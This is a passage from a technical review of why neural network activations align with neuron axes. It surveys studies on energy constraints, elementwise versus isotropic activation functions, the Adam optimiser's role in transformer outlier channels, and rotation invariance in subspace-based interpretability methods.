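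The theorem applies to independent features with the same variance and the same symmetric range. The total variance of the neurons is fixed so that the network can't save energy by setting all activations to zero. A second theorem covers a network that never receives the features directly and has to reconstruct mixtures of them. The published version of this theorem was wrong, and the corrected version also requires the activations to be a linear function of the features and the readout weights to have a fixed total size. Whittington and colleagues give a counterexample without these assumptions.

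They then trained networks on mixtures of six independent features. In linear networks with one hidden layer, neurons specialised only when the researchers combined non-negative activations, a penalty on activity and a penalty on weights. Without the weight penalty, a network could shrink its activations and compensate with larger weights. A sparsity penalty didn't have the same effect, so they attribute the benefit of ReLU to non-negativity rather than sparsity. In ReLU networks with five hidden layers, every layer separated the features. When they cubed the inputs, so that the network had to undo a nonlinear distortion, the early layers mixed features and only the later ones separated them.

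A feature with several dimensions, such as a position in space, needs several neurons. In this theory, each feature has its own neurons, so those neurons' axes span its subspace. Whittington and colleagues point out that the theory does not determine how a feature is laid out across its neurons.

### Range matters more than independence

Real features are rarely independent, which limits how much the first theorem can explain. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu et al., 2024) replaces independence with a weaker condition. Mixing features in one neuron uses more energy than separating them only if the features reach their worst values on the same input. If they never do, the neuron needs a smaller constant, and mixing can use less energy.

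The table compares two cases in which A and B each range from −1 to 1, with an average of 0 and no correlation. In the first, every combination occurs, so the values fill a square. In the second, the absolute values of A and B never add up to more than 1, so the values fill a diamond and A and B are never both at an extreme.

| Possible values | Squared constants, neurons along A and B | Squared constants, neurons at 45 degrees |
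|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Diamond | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |

A and B are uncorrelated in both cases, but the aligned neurons use less energy with the square, and the mixed neurons use less with the diamond.

Dorrell and colleagues proved an exact version of this condition for linear autoencoders, networks that encode their input and then reconstruct it. The lowest value of each feature and the covariances between features determine an ellipse (or its counterpart in more dimensions). Neurons in the most efficient solution specialise if and only if this ellipse lies inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains every data point. In the example, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square but not the diamond. A single extreme data point can therefore determine whether neurons specialise, and Dorrell and colleagues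 built a dataset in which removing one point turned specialised neurons into mixed ones.

The theory doesn't cover nonlinear networks, but they followed the same pattern. In one task, a ReLU network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to output which of nine regions contained it and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. When all combinations were equally common, separate neurons represented the two answers. Dorrell and colleagues then made the answers statistically dependent, either by removing the extreme combinations or by adding a correlation that left every combination possible. Removing combinations made individual neurons mix the two answers much more, even when the amount of dependence was the same.

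It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary networks. The networks in these experiments had explicit penalties on activity and weights, and without such constraints the neurons in the pixel task did not specialise. Dorrell and colleagues name ReLU and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, as counterparts of their constraints, and many ordinary networks have both. A direct penalty on activity is less common. The argument also depends on non-negative activations, so it can't explain alignment in a layer whose activation function returns negative values.

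### Moving the special directions

In almost every network, the axes in which the activations are stored are also the axes along which the activation function works. Alignment with one is then alignment with the other. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, separated the two by applying tanh, a function that squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, along a different set of axes. For an orthonormal basis b₁, …, bₙ, the new function is

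σ(x) = tanh(x·b₁)b₁ + … + tanh(x·bₙ)bₙ

This has the same effect as rotating the vector into the new basis, applying tanh to each coordinate and rotating back. If alignment comes from the activation function, activation vectors should gather around the new directions instead of the neuron axes.

Bird tests where activation vectors gather by taking two of the special directions and turning a "spotlight" through a full circle in the plane that contains both. At each angle, Bird measures the share of all activation vectors that lie within a cone around the spotlight. In the main experiment, the cone extends about 26 degrees to each side. If the vectors cluster along the special directions, the share peaks when the spotlight points along either one.

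The networks were small, fully connected autoencoders trained on MNIST or CIFAR images. Bird measured the narrow middle layer, which had 10 or 24 neurons. He trained the networks for 100 epochs by gradient descent with momentum, and left out normalisation, regularisation and other components that might also favour particular directions. In the simplest networks, no activation function came before the measured layer, so its vectors could point in any direction. Any alignment had to come from training the earlier weights to suit the activation function that followed.

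In a 24-neuron network trained on MNIST, clear peaks appeared along the special directions after training but not before. In some planes the share varied by around 90% of the dataset, while in many others it stayed close to zero. Bird also measured a 10-neuron network along three sets of directions. The special directions produced a strong signal, random directions produced none, and the neuron axes produced only one small peak, which did not match the axes' positions.

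Bird also varied the number of special directions, and the vectors didn't always gather on them. With 25 evenly spaced directions in 24 dimensions, they clustered between the special directions in the small networks and along them in the larger ones. With many more directions than dimensions, the result varied from network to network, and the clusters were sometimes so diffuse that Bird had to widen the cone to about 53 degrees to detect them. So the activation function determined which directions mattered, but not whether the vectors would cluster along them or between them. Bird suggests a trade-off between capacity and interference. A layer with 10 neurons has 20 directions along its axes, counting positive and negative separately, and 1,024 diagonals, which offer more room but cause more interference.

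The evidence that these special directions are interpretable is weaker. Bird picked out a few by hand and compared their activations across image classes. One separated ships and aeroplanes from frogs, horses and deer, and Bird interpreted it as a detector for sky and water as opposed to woodland. Bird describes such interpretations as subjective, and some other directions showed no difference between classes.

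### Removing the special directions

Moving the special directions leaves open what would happen without any. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared ordinary tanh with an isotropic version, one that treats all directions alike:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) x/‖x‖

Isotropic tanh changes the length of a vector but not its direction. Rotating the input therefore rotates the output, so f(Qx) = Qf(x) for every rotation Q. It agrees with ordinary tanh along the neuron axes but differs elsewhere. For x = (1, 1), ordinary tanh gives (0.76, 0.76), which has length 1.08, whereas isotropic tanh gives (0.63, 0.63), which has length 0.89. If a vector of the same original length lies on a neuron axis, both functions shorten it to 0.89. Ordinary tanh therefore compresses a vector less if it lies on a diagonal than if it lies on a neuron axis, and training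 can exploit this difference.

Bird trained five autoencoders with each function on CIFAR images, with 18 neurons in the middle layer. This time Bird projected activation vectors onto the planes between pairs of neuron axes, leaving out any vector more than about 41 degrees from the plane. With ordinary tanh, the vectors collapsed during training into narrow beams, most of them along the axes or diagonals. With the isotropic version, they formed a smooth cloud with no consistent relation to the axes. The number of vectors close enough to a plane to be plotted rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 with ordinary tanh and stayed near 2,000 with the isotropic version. This hundredfold increase overstates the growth in the number of images with aligned vectors, because a vector along an axis is counted once for each of the 17 planes containing that axis.

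Deeper autoencoders with the isotropic function did form some clusters, but at angles unrelated to the neuron axes. Clusters can therefore come from the data or the task, but whether they align with the axes seems to depend on the activation function. Ordinary Leaky ReLU and an isotropic version of it showed the same contrast. Leaky ReLU doesn't level off for large inputs as tanh does, so the result doesn't depend on levelling off. The energy argument doesn't apply to these networks, because both tanh and Leaky ReLU allow negative values and the networks had no energy penalty. Bird proposes instead that some regions of an uneven function are more useful for the computation than others, and that training moves vectors towards them. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't measure how useful each region is.

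Bird (2026) shows in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* that a layer with isotropic activation functions can be simplified without changing what the network computes. Any matrix W can be written as RΛQᵀ, where R and Q are rotations and Λ is zero except on its diagonal. Rotating before an isotropic function gives the same result as rotating after it, so the neighbouring layers can absorb R and Q. This leaves the middle layer with Λ, which connects each neuron to just one neuron in the next layer. An ordinary network can't be simplified this way because the order matters with ReLU and tanh. Like the residual stream in the 2021 argument, the hidden layers of an isotropic network can be rotated without changing the network's output if the weights are adjusted to match, so any set of axes could equally be called the neurons.

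Bird's experiments show that an elementwise function is enough to produce alignment when nothing else in the network favours particular directions, but not how much of the alignment in ordinary networks has this cause. The measured layers had at most 24 neurons, compared to 14,336 in an MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and the networks only reconstructed small images. Bird also reports preliminary evidence that the beams come with higher reconstruction errors. If so, the beams may be a side effect of the activation function and do nothing for the task.

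### Evidence from larger networks

Two studies published as conference abstracts in 2025 tested the nonlinearity explanation in more typical networks and reached different conclusions. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) asked whether the favoured axes help a network do its task. They trained 180 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs. Each network was trained partly to either match or avoid the axes of a reference network in a given layer, as measured by Khosla and Williams's soft matching. At every layer, the networks that matched the reference classified images more accurately than those that avoided it (p < 0.0001), and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

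Srivastava and colleagues take this as support for the view that certain axes improve performance in the presence of activation functions. However, soft matching depends on the information a layer carries as well as the axes it uses. A network that matches a trained reference may learn useful information from it, and one that avoids the reference may have to give up useful information. Training networks to match a rotated copy of the reference would separate these effects, because the copy contains the same information along different axes. The abstract also doesn't report the size of the difference in accuracy, so a significant effect might still be small.

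In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) looked for specialised neurons in layers with no activation function at their output. They used the activations of image networks to predict one person's brain activity, recorded by functional MRI while the person looked at photographs. They then refitted the prediction using only the neurons with the largest weights. If a small share of the neurons predicts almost as well as the whole layer, the relevant information is concentrated in those neurons.

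The researchers repeated this after random rotations and after a rotation to the principal components, the axes that capture as much of the variance as possible. They scored each network as

specialisation = (neurons − random axes) / (principal components − random axes)

where each term stands for how well small subsets of those axes predict brain activity. A score of 0 means that the neurons do no better than random axes, and a score of 1 means that they do as well as the principal components. Some vision transformers reached about 1, although their layers have no activation function at the output. Networks with the same transformer architecture also differed according to their training. Those trained to match images with text, or trained without labels, had more specialised neurons than those trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

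Units can therefore specialise without an activation function at the layer's output, and the architecture alone doesn't determine how much they specialise. This seems to conflict with Godfrey and colleagues' finding that rotation did no harm in a ResNet-50 without its output ReLU, but the two studies measured different things. Godfrey and colleagues counted units that match labelled concepts, in networks trained to classify ImageNet. Robinson and Bonner measured how few units are needed to predict brain activity, and those units need not represent recognisable concepts. Robinson and Bonner's evidence also comes from a single person's brain.

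An activation function elsewhere in a network may still affect a layer that has none at its output, as it did in the middle layers of Bird's autoencoders. In a transformer, however, a matrix multiplication separates the residual stream from the activation functions, and it can absorb a rotation of the stream. Robinson and Bonner therefore suggest learning and optimisation as a complementary cause of basis alignment, particularly optimisers that keep a separate running average for each weight.

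## How the Adam optimizer gives the residual stream a preferred basis

In trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream, known as outlier channels, hold far larger values than the rest. This is unexpected because the matrices around the stream can compensate for any rotation of it. A feature's direction should therefore be random relative to the coordinate axes, and in a stream of d dimensions the feature should contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each coordinate.

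In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why these extreme values lie on single axes. They recorded the activations of a language model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional residual stream on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers.

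### The kurtosis test

Because the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also used kurtosis, which needs no threshold. For an activation vector with coordinates xᵢ and average coordinate μ,

kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / (average of (xᵢ − μ)²)²

They calculated this for many tokens and took the mean. Without a privileged basis, the result should be 3, for the following reasons:

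1. If no basis is privileged, each feature has a random direction.
2. One can generate a random direction by drawing every coordinate from the same Gaussian distribution and rescaling the vector to length 1. The coordinates of a random direction therefore behave like Gaussian samples.
3. An activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. Sums and multiples of independent Gaussians are also Gaussian.
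4. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3.

The kurtosis of the stored activations was far above 3, but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. A kurtosis far above 3 indicates a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, because features could lie exactly on the axes and still produce a kurtosis of 3 if their values followed a Gaussian distribution.

A single channel can greatly increase the kurtosis. If 1,279 coordinates come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the last coordinate is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation spreads the outlier over all the coordinates, changing a typical one by about 20/√1,280 = 0.56, and the kurtosis falls to about 3, the value for a Gaussian.

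### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

The first suspect was layer normalisation, which depends on the axes in two ways. It subtracts the average coordinate from every coordinate, and it multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah replaced it with

αx / RMS(x)

where RMS(x) is the square root of the average squared coordinate and α is a single learned number. This works the same way in every orthonormal basis. The modified model performed as well as the original, and its activations were at least as heavy-tailed. Outliers can therefore form without any help from layer normalisation, although this doesn't show that layer normalisation could never cause them.

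The second possible cause was rounding. Computers store each activation with limited precision and lose digits when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, the researchers rotated the trained model's stream and adjusted every matrix to match. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, was about 3.02 before the rotation and barely changed. Training from a different random seed changed it much more. The trained model therefore doesn't depend on its stream axes, so the cause of the preferred basis must act during training.

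Rounding could still affect the gradients, so the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the modules. In one, every module used the same rotation R, receiving Rx instead of x and writing Rᵀy instead of y. These rotations cancel because RRᵀ is the identity, so without rounding this model would train exactly like the original. In the other, every read and write had its own rotation, so the modules shared no axes.

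| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis at the MLP's input, after any rotation |
|---|---|---|
| No added rotations | Far above 3 | Far above 3 |
| One shared rotation | About 3 | Far above 3 |
| Independent rotations | About 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

Both models reached the same loss as the original. With a shared rotation, the outliers appeared along the axes in which the modules store their weights and disappeared from the stream's coordinates. If rounding in the stream had caused them, they would have stayed there. With independent rotations, the outliers almost vanished, which suggests that the layers build them up together and need common axes to do so.

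Elhage, Lasenby and Olah provisionally attributed the residual stream's preferred basis to the Adam optimiser. After ruling out other explanations, they considered Adam the most likely cause because it treats each stored weight separately, but they could not exclude a mechanism that nobody had identified.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

Gradient descent updates the list of weights θ by subtracting a multiple of the gradient g:

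θ ← θ − ηg

where η is the learning rate. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The square, the square root and the division act on each entry separately. The constants β₁ and β₂ control how quickly the influence of old gradients on the averages decays, m̂ and v̂ are the averages corrected for starting at zero, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v̂ makes steps about the same size for weights with consistently small gradients as for weights with consistently large ones.

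If we rotate the coordinates of weight space by a matrix Q, the weights θ become Qθ and the gradient g becomes Qg. Gradient descent with learning rate η moves the rotated weights to Qθ − ηQg = Q(θ − ηg), so the rotated run follows a rotated copy of the original path. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, prove this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of data at each step. The proof fails for Adam because Adam uses the squared entries of the gradient, and squaring the entries of Qg doesn't generally give Q times the squared entries of g.

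Adam's first step depends on the choice of axes. At that point m̂ = g and v̂ = g², so if we ignore ε, Adam keeps only the sign of each entry of g. For g = (0.6, 0.8), it subtracts η(1, 1). If we turn the axes by 53 degrees so that the first one runs along the gradient, g becomes (1, 0) and Adam subtracts η(1, 0), which is η(0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. Gradient descent subtracts η(0.6, 0.8) in both cases.

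### Replacing or rotating Adam

This makes Adam a plausible cause of outlier channels, but only training with other optimisers can confirm it. A small 2024 experiment trained the same 12-million-parameter language model on simple children's stories using either Adam or SGD with momentum. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

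Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, found a way to keep most of Adam's speed. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, gives each set of weights its own fixed random rotation Q and then does the following at each step:

1. It rotates the gradient g to Qg.
2. It updates Adam's running averages with Qg and calculates Adam's step from them.
3. It multiplies the step by Qᵀ to return it to the original coordinates and applies it to the weights.

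OrthoAdam still depends on axes, but they are random and differ between sets of weights. As in the 2023 model with independent rotations, the layers share no axes along which outliers could form.

Kaul and colleagues also changed the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. An ordinary softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere, usually on the first token. The modified version lets the weights add up to less than 1. The table shows results for GPT-2-style models with about 130 million parameters. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

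| Optimiser | Normalisation | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One scale | Modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | One scale | Modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | One scale | Modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | One scale | Modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One scale | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One scale | Ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |
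| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one scale per channel | Modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | Layer normalisation | Modified | 188.4 | 26.6 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps as the others. RMSProp divides by the running average of squared gradients but has no momentum, while SGD with momentum averages the gradients but doesn't divide. Since RMSProp produced far more outliers, the division is probably the main cause of Adam's outliers.

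The last three rows show that rotating Adam is not enough to remove the outliers. They came back when the normalisation had a separate scale for each channel, as in RMSNorm or layer normalisation. This is compatible with the 2023 experiment, which found that layer normalisation was not responsible for the outliers. That experiment removed the normalisation's dependence on the axes but kept Adam's, whereas these runs removed Adam's and kept the normalisation's. Together, the results suggest that either dependence can produce outliers without the other.

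The effect of the ordinary softmax is harder to explain, because attention scores are dot products and don't depend on the stream's axes. In a longer GPT-2 run with OrthoAdam and the ordinary softmax, most of the effect came from the first token, where kurtosis was 446, compared with 20 for the other tokens. But in a small Llama-2-style model with the ordinary softmax, kurtosis on the other tokens was about 170 with either Adam or OrthoAdam. Kaul and colleagues regard outlier channels and excessive attention to the first token as unrelated problems, a view that is hard to reconcile with the Llama result.

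Adam's effect also depends on normalisation independently of per-channel scales. He, Noci and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* that outliers formed even when the normalisation had no learned scales. They then removed the usual normalisation layers, weakened each module's contribution to the stream and added a separate control on attention scores. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, still trained with a version of Adam, this reduced kurtosis by up to four orders of magnitude without slowing training. They measured kurtosis over the channels' average sizes, which is a slightly different quantity. Adam's dependence on the axes therefore doesn't always lead to extreme outliers.

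### Whether the stored axes help training

Maes and colleagues found in 2024 that Adam's preference for the stored axes can speed up training, though it would seem to be a side effect with no benefit if the 2023 models trained equally well with rotations. Like Kaul and colleagues, Maes and colleagues rotated the gradients before Adam used them and rotated the step back afterwards. Rotating all the weights of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 together slowed training by 16%. Training slowed by 96% for a small vision transformer but was barely affected for a convolutional ResNet-50.

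Rotating all the weights makes the running averages of squared gradients more alike across coordinates, because each new coordinate mixes many weights. Adam's step sizes then vary less across coordinates, and Maes and colleagues attribute the slowdown to this. When they instead rotated each weight matrix to axes calculated from its own gradient, training was faster than with the stored axes.

The results seem to conflict partly because the rotations mix different numbers of weights. The shared rotation of 2023 cancels out, so the equal loss in that model is not evidence about Adam. The independent rotations change the axes in which Adam works, but they mix weights only within each matrix. In matrices that read from the stream, they mix only weights that lead into the same neuron, and Maes and colleagues found that such rotations did no harm. In matrices that write to the stream, they mix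 weights that start from the same neuron, which slowed training in the 2024 experiments, though less than rotating everything together. The 2023 loss curves also differed slightly at first and became indistinguishable within about a billion tokens, so a small slowdown might have gone unnoticed.

Adam's dependence on coordinates can change what a network learns, as well as where it stores its features. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, trained a two-layer ReLU network to separate two classes of points in a plane. One class formed two clusters and the other formed one. Adam learned a bent boundary close to the best possible one, while gradient descent learned a straight line. When the researchers rotated the data by less than six degrees, Adam also learned a straight line, and it was worse than the one from gradient descent.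 The network could still have represented the bent boundary, because its first weight matrix could have absorbed the rotation. The researchers proved the effect for a simplified Adam that uses only the signs of the current gradient, and confirmed it for Adam in experiments. The task was artificial and had only two dimensions.

### Muon

Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, updates each weight matrix as a whole. Like SGD with momentum, it keeps a running average M of the gradient. It writes M as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ is diagonal, and updates the weights with

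polar(M) = UVᵀ

Muon updates a weight matrix using polar(M), where M is the running average of the matrix's gradients. This gives every direction in the matrix the same step size, regardless of the axes. *Muon-C* (Qing and Li, 2026) shows that polar(LMR) = L polar(M) R for any rotations L and R. If the residual stream rotates by Q, M becomes MQᵀ for a matrix that reads from it, and Muon's update becomes polar(M)Qᵀ. The update rotates with the stream, so Muon doesn't favour any of the stream's axes.

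*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that developers usually combine Muon with Adam, which trains parameters such as embeddings and biases. The embeddings are the first vectors to enter the residual stream, so they could pass Adam's preferred axes on to every later layer.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. They wanted to prevent outliers because extreme values make it harder to store activations with only a few bits. Besides changing the optimiser, they replaced the per-channel scales in the normalisation with a single scale, and added learned matrices after the embedding and before the output layer to spread any outliers over many channels.

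| Weight matrices | Embeddings | Single scale | Added matrices | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | No | No | 1,818.56 |
| Muon | Adam | No | No | 1,575.12 |
| Muon | Muon | No | No | 361.35 |
| Muon | Adam | No | Yes | 703.23 |
| Muon | Adam | Yes | No | 66.69 |
| Muon | Adam | Yes | Yes | 0.04 |

Park and colleagues say that Muon eliminates privileged bases, but using it as usual, with Adam for the embeddings, left most of the excess kurtosis in place. Replacing Adam for the embeddings too made a large difference, as did removing the per-channel scales. The table doesn't include a model with Muon throughout, a single scale and no added matrices, which would have shown whether the matrices are necessary without Adam. With all three changes, a model trained on a trillion tokens also remained free of outliers.

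Newer versions of Muon may bring back some dependence on the axes. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) lists several, including one that adjusts the learning rate for each neuron and normalises each row of the update. In a matrix that writes to the stream, a row usually corresponds to one stream coordinate, so normalising by row treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

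An optimiser's dependence on coordinates also doesn't reliably predict how large outliers will be. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models with six optimisers and measured the ratio of the largest activation in each vector to the median. Muon had the lowest ratio. Among models trained to the same loss, Shampoo had the highest, even though it also works on whole matrices and is closely related to Muon. Higher learning rates increased the ratio for every optimiser.

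Changing the optimizer after pretraining seems to matter less. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam and Muon in fine-tuning on eight tasks. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly lower with Adam on two, and about equal on the other two. This may be because fine-tuning mostly preserves the axes that pretraining established, but the comparison doesn't test that.

### What outlier channels do

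Kaul and colleagues suggest that outlier channels are an artefact of the optimiser. They doubt that the channels are unusually large features that happen to lie on an axis, because the same channels are extreme whatever the input. However, a channel can be useful to the model without representing anything about the input.

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found such channels in several recent language models and argue that these channels control the size of the other activations. RMSNorm divides every coordinate by the vector's RMS, so one very large coordinate shrinks all the others. For example, if 1,279 coordinates have a typical size of 1 and the last is 100, the RMS is about 3, and normalisation reduces the others to about a third of their size. The learned scale for an outlier channel is often very small, such as 0.006 compared to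 an average of about 1, so little of the outlier itself reaches the next module.

To test this, Qiu and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters and limited the size of their activations. Training failed with a limit of 100 and succeeded with a limit of 1,000, though the final loss was slightly higher. When they instead added a learned gate that could rescale the activations directly, the outliers shrank and the loss improved slightly. A model therefore doesn't need outliers if it has another way to rescale its activations, but removing them without providing one hurts training.

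This role explains why a large value would be useful to a model, but not why it lies on an axis, since a component of a given size increases the RMS by the same amount in any direction. One possible reason is that per-channel scales can suppress an outlier on a single axis while leaving the other channels alone, which they cannot do for an outlier spread over all the channels. This would fit the results in which per-channel scales brought outliers back, but none of these experiments tests it directly.

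*S2D* (2026), a paper on making activations easier to compress, distinguishes the size of outliers from their direction. It describes their extreme size as mostly an artefact of optimisation, but holds that the dominant directions in the weights carry meaning. Even if they do, they need not lie along coordinate axes.

### From outlier channels to features

Outlier channels do not show that most interpretable features are aligned with the stream's axes. In the 2023 model, outliers made up between 2% and 5% of the dimensions in a typical layer. Even if features had arbitrary directions in the remaining dimensions, the outliers would still give the vectors a high kurtosis.

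Kurtosis can also miss aligned features. If we replace the coordinate of 20 in the earlier example with a feature that has a value of 3 and lies exactly on one axis, the kurtosis is 3.02, almost the same as with no aligned features. The values near 3 for SGD and OrthoAdam therefore show that extreme channels are absent, but they don't rule out weaker alignment.

De Varda and colleagues measured how much information the stored axes carry about features, and found slightly more than in randomly rotated axes. This is more direct evidence about features, but it doesn't show that Adam caused the advantage. To test that, one could train matching models with Adam and OrthoAdam, using a single normalisation scale and the modified softmax in both, and compare how well their axes track labelled features. If Adam aligns ordinary features and not only outliers, the stored axes' advantage over random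 rotations should be larger in the model trained with Adam.

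## What a search for subspaces makes independent of the basis

A researcher who doesn't want to rely on the stored axes can look for feature subspaces instead of single directions, since a plane stays the same whichever axes describe it. But calling such a search "rotation-invariant" can mean any of three things:

- The method is rotation-equivariant, so it finds the same structure in any orthonormal coordinates.
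- Each unit that the method reports is independent of the basis inside it.
- The strength that the method assigns to a feature stays the same as the activation vector moves around within the feature's subspace.

A method can have one of these properties without the others. An SAE is rotation-equivariant but reports single directions. A method that sorts neurons into groups and reports the subspace each group spans has units with no preferred basis, but it isn't rotation-equivariant because the groups must consist of neurons.

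### Equivariance without subspaces

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. These are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C, which means that Cv = λv, where λ is the variance along v. If every activation vector x becomes Qx, the covariance matrix becomes QCQᵀ, and

QCQᵀ(Qv) = QCv = λQv

The new components are therefore the old ones rotated by Q, with the same variances.

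The same holds for the SAE objective. For rotated activations Qx, we replace the encoder E with EQᵀ, the decoder D with QD and the decoder's constant d with Qd. The feature values don't change, because ReLU(EQᵀQx + c) = ReLU(Ex + c). The rebuilt vector becomes Qx̂, which is as far from Qx as x̂ was from x, and the dictionary directions keep their length of 1. Every dictionary for the original activations therefore has a rotated counterpart with the same loss.

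An equivariant method can give the same wrong answer in every basis. Suppose features A and B from the earlier example each have the value 1 on a tenth of all inputs, and never on the same input. Their variances are equal and their correlation is negative, so the principal components in their plane are equal mixtures of A and B, whatever the coordinates. The SAE's sparsity penalty is lower for A and B themselves than for these mixtures. An input with only A active has values of 1 and 0 along A and B, which add up to 1, but the absolute values along the two mixtures add up to 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41.

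The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out that rotating the basis inside a subspace doesn't change PCA's reconstruction error, but usually destroys the sparsity of a sparse code. Sparsity can thus select single directions without reference to the neuron axes.

Most SAEs are trained with Adam, which can break the equivariance. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compares training runs in original and transformed coordinates. With random rotations, the parameters trained with Adam differed from those of the original run by up to 0.91 times their own size within 40 steps, after allowing for the rotation. When the transformation only reordered the axes and flipped signs, the difference was no larger than rounding error. With gradient descent, the runs matched under both kinds of transformation. An SAE trained with Adam might therefore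 find a different dictionary after a rotation, even though the best dictionary is the same. To judge whether this matters, one would have to compare that difference with the difference between dictionaries trained from different random seeds.

### The freedom inside a block

A block of b orthonormal directions forms the rows of a matrix D. If z is the row of b values for one input, the block contributes the point zD to the activation vector. For any b × b rotation Q,

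zD = z(QᵀQ)D = (zQᵀ)(QD)

because QᵀQ is the identity. The values change from z to zQᵀ and the directions from D to QD, but the point stays where it is. This is the within-block rotation freedom.

Only the length of z is the same in every basis. A rotation can turn any vector into any other vector of the same length, so a quantity that no rotation changes can't distinguish between them. For example, if z = (3, 4), turning the basis by about 53 degrees gives (5, 0). The length is still 5, but the sum of absolute values falls from 7 to 5, so an ordinary sparsity penalty would favour the second basis even though both describe the same point.

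Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, use this identity to argue that the basic unit is the subspace, and that a penalty should depend only on the length of the vector in each block. They also do not apply ReLU to the individual values in a block, because that would limit the feature to the region where every value is non-negative. The basis determines which directions fall in that region, which covers a quarter of all directions in a plane and only 1 in 65,536 in a block of 16 dimensions.

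Rotating the basis within a block preserves the shape of the data there, because the same rotation applies to every input and leaves the dot product between the values for any two inputs unchanged. If weekdays lie on a circle, the angle between Monday and Tuesday doesn't depend on the basis. Only the position of zero degrees and the direction in which angles increase are arbitrary.

### Constant strength within a subspace

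If a feature moves around a circle of radius r centred on the origin, its two coordinates are r cos θ and r sin θ. Each coordinate changes with the angle θ, but the vector's length is always r. A block can therefore separate the feature's strength, r, from its position on the circle, θ, which no single direction in the plane can do.

Length within a subspace measures a feature's strength only if the feature moves at a constant distance from the origin. On a circle of radius 1 centred at (2, 0), the length varies between 1 and 3 as the feature moves around the circle. On a helix, the length also depends on the position along the helix. Reporting a subspace doesn't guarantee that the measured strength is constant, and two methods can report the same subspace but measure strength inside it differently.

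A constant length is also not evidence that the subspace represents a single feature. If A stands for a car and B for a cat, an input with A = 1 and B = 0 has length 1 in the plane of A and B, and so does an input with A = 0 and B = 1.

### How much of the choice of basis disappears

Choosing an orthonormal basis in d dimensions means choosing a direction, then another at right angles to it, and so on. The first direction takes d − 1 numbers to specify and each later one takes one fewer, so the basis has d(d − 1)/2 degrees of freedom.

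By the same argument, choosing a basis inside a block of size b takes b(b − 1)/2 numbers, and a subspace search doesn't have to make this choice. If orthogonal blocks of sizes b₁, b₂, … fill the whole space, the number of degrees of freedom left is

d(d − 1)/2 − Σ bᵢ(bᵢ − 1)/2 = (d² − Σ bᵢ²)/2

because the sizes add up to d. The table shows the result for 768 dimensions, the width of the residual stream in the smallest GPT-2 model.

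| Blocks | Degrees of freedom left | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| 768 of size 1 | 294,528 | 0% |
| 384 of size 2 | 294,144 | 0.1% |
| 48 of size 16 | 288,768 | 2.0% |
| 12 of size 64 | 270,336 | 8.2% |
| 2 of size 384 | 147,456 | 49.9% |
| 1 of size 768 | 0 | 100% |

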